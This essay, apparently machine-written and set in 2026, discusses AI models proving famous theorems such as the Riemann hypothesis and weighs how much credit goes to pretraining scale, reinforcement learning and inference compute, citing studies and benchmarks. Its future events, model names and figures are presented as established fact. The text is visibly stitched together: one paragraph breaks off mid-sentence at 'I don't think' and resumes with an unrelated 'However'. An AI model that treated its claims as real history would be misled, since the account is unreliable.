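In 2026, AI reached beyond-genius level at proving theorems that someone has already stated precisely. In November it solved the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of the best number theorists had worked on without success. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that people had named this problem in advance as the test, so the result can't be explained, as earlier ones could, by AI solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it.

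Almost nobody predicted it. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050. Professional forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize, would be solved by the end of the year (Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). OpenAI's model had already solved another of the seven in September, which concerned the equations that describe how fluids move. These misses are a good reason to distrust confident claims about what models can't do.

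There are two objections to calling this beyond-genius work. One is that the advantage might be only stamina. Jacob Tsimerman, who worked on the companion paper for the unit distance result, says AIs can work "for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed". If a person could have found the same proof given enough years, the model was merely faster. There is even a candidate: Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. By his own account it is far from ready and has many problems, but if he can repair it, the hypothesis was within human reach. I don't think

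However, a lack of time could explain 167 years of failed attempts, and a proof too large for one person to hold in mind differs from one person's work in more than speed.

The other objection is that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. Tao has said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Williams notes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains either. Thomas Bloom, who also worked on the unit distance paper, asked whether the result had taught mathematicians something new about the problem, and answered with "a moderated yes". Huiberts complains that OpenAI's manuscripts contain errors, fail to credit earlier ideas and explain little. Models have not yet been shown to match the best mathematicians at choosing questions, building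 theories and explaining them.

### How to divide the credit

None of the four results tests scaling alone, because the models combine pretraining, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and inference-time compute. Mathematics suits the last two unusually well because Lean can check a proof automatically.

The pace of progress also suggests that model size was not the main cause. The unit distance and Riemann hypothesis results came only six months apart. If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles in six months, which would add about one point on Epoch AI's index, according to the estimates from Claude's larger and smaller models. OpenAI or Anthropic may have moved to a much larger model between the two results, but better training and more inference are more likely explanations.

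Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) tried to separate the effects of inference-time compute and reinforcement learning. It used OpenAI's published charts of how o1, the company's first reasoning model, scored on competition mathematics at different amounts of compute. A hundredfold increase in inference-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore added about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference compute. At that rate, matching an m-fold increase in inference compute takes roughly an m²-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, so matching a hundredfold increase takes roughly a ten-thousandfold one.

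Ord concludes that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. Increasing it seemed cheap because developers started with so little. He estimates that by late 2025 they had increased it about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would cost about a million times as much as the first.

One reply is that the two kinds of compute can't be credited separately. A model without reasoning training gains much less from thinking longer, so some of what Ord credits to inference belongs to the training that made it useful. His slopes also come from one early model on one test. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing methods, and found that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

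R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain is reached, and B sets how steep the curve is. Some changes in method raised the ceiling, while others only reduced the compute needed to approach it, so a slope measured on o1 may not apply to later models. But each curve flattened, which supports Ord's broader point that more of the same reinforcement learning eventually yields little further improvement.

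The same experiments suggest that a larger base model makes later training more effective and reduces the compute it needs. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters surpassed the performance ceiling of an 8-billion-parameter model using only a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Both models were tiny by 2026 standards, and they differed in more than size, so the result is encouraging for very large models but doesn't show how much they would gain.

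### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

If reinforcement learning only draws out what a model learned in pretraining, then pretraining sets the limit on what the finished model can do. Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With a chance p of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

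1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise that 2% to 60%, which greatly helps anyone who wants one answer but doesn't add to the set of problems the model can solve given enough attempts.

They found roughly this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models solved more when both had enough attempts. Training made successful approaches more common and apparently displaced some rarer ones. By contrast, training on a stronger model's worked solutions extended the range of problems a model could solve.

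Later work weakened the conclusion. Many competition problems have a whole number as their answer, so a base model can reach the right one through faulty reasoning if it tries often enough. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt on these problems only if its reasoning was also correct, and the trained models then stayed ahead of their base models even with many attempts. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some problems that its base model never solved, however many attempts it had. Short training on familiar problems may therefore mostly sharpen existing abilities, while longer and more varied training can add new ones.

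For research mathematics, the distinction matters little in practice. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 correct steps and a base model gets each one right 95% of the time. It would produce the whole proof about once in 2 × 10^22 attempts. The base model has the ability in the sense of Yue and colleagues, but no one could run enough attempts to find the proof.

Pretraining still clearly contributes to these results. The unit distance proof depended on knowing algebraic number theory well enough to use it in geometry, and a model gets that breadth mainly from its training text. A larger model might make more such connections. Keeping a long argument coherent and discarding approaches that fail depend more on reinforcement learning and inference-time compute.

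### Unreliable on easy questions

Models that can prove famous theorems still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) collects 544 such questions, built from ones that some model had already gotten wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When answers had to be consistently correct across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of each question, the average fell to 86%.

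A specialist who made a basic mistake that often would need constant supervision. Such mistakes add up over a long job unless something catches them, as the proof checker Lean does in mathematics. OpenAI hadn't used Lean on three manuscripts that it had to withdraw in October because of a sign error.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on the exam, and longer reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. Extra inference-time compute can't easily make up for a detail the model failed to see. Pretraining on more images might help, but the results come from finished models made by different companies, so they don't show whether size alone would help.

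### Work without a checker

Alpöge's attempt at a readable proof is a good example of the unevenness. Claude helped to prove the theorem, which a computer could check, but the attempt to explain it to mathematicians, which only people can judge, ended in a quarter of a million useless pages. Claude's forecasting was no better. When someone asked it how likely such an effort was to succeed within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called any figure above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". (Human forecasters were badly wrong too, though few were so sure of themselves.)

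Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything with a definite test, including parts of AI research. Williams considers the possibility that they don't work much beyond mathematics and code. A model could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because much professional work has no definite test.

Scores on practical work fit that picture. Kimi K3 and its rivals failed most of the simulated bank requests, and Claude Fable 5.2 failed most of the Remote Labor Index. But the Remote Labor Index also provides some of the better evidence that size helps. Fable scored almost twice as high on it as the cheaper and presumably smaller Opus 5.5, while the two had similar scores on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0. Larger pretraining may help most on tasks where later training has no automatic score to learn from. Two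 tests are weak evidence for that, and Anthropic may have trained the two models differently.

### Slow learning after training

Experts also keep learning on the job, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after deployment. Teaching a model a new skill through reinforcement learning takes a great many attempts.

This is partly because a score gives the model so little information. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, and only about 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Spread over an attempt of 20,000 tokens, that is 0.000004 bits per token. A typical token in pretraining carries about 2.6 bits, some 600,000 times as much, though much of that is useless for any particular skill. Ord makes a similar argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A field where each attempt takes a month in a laboratory could never supply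 enough attempts.

Models can learn much faster from material in their context. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar and a word list for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and the model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Larger pretraining probably helps, since OpenAI found with GPT-3 in 2020 that bigger models gained more from examples in the prompt. But the model has to process the material again for each conversation or keep it in the KV cache, and what it learns in one conversation doesn't change its parameters. Years of experience in a profession would not fit in a million tokens, and much of that experience was never written down.
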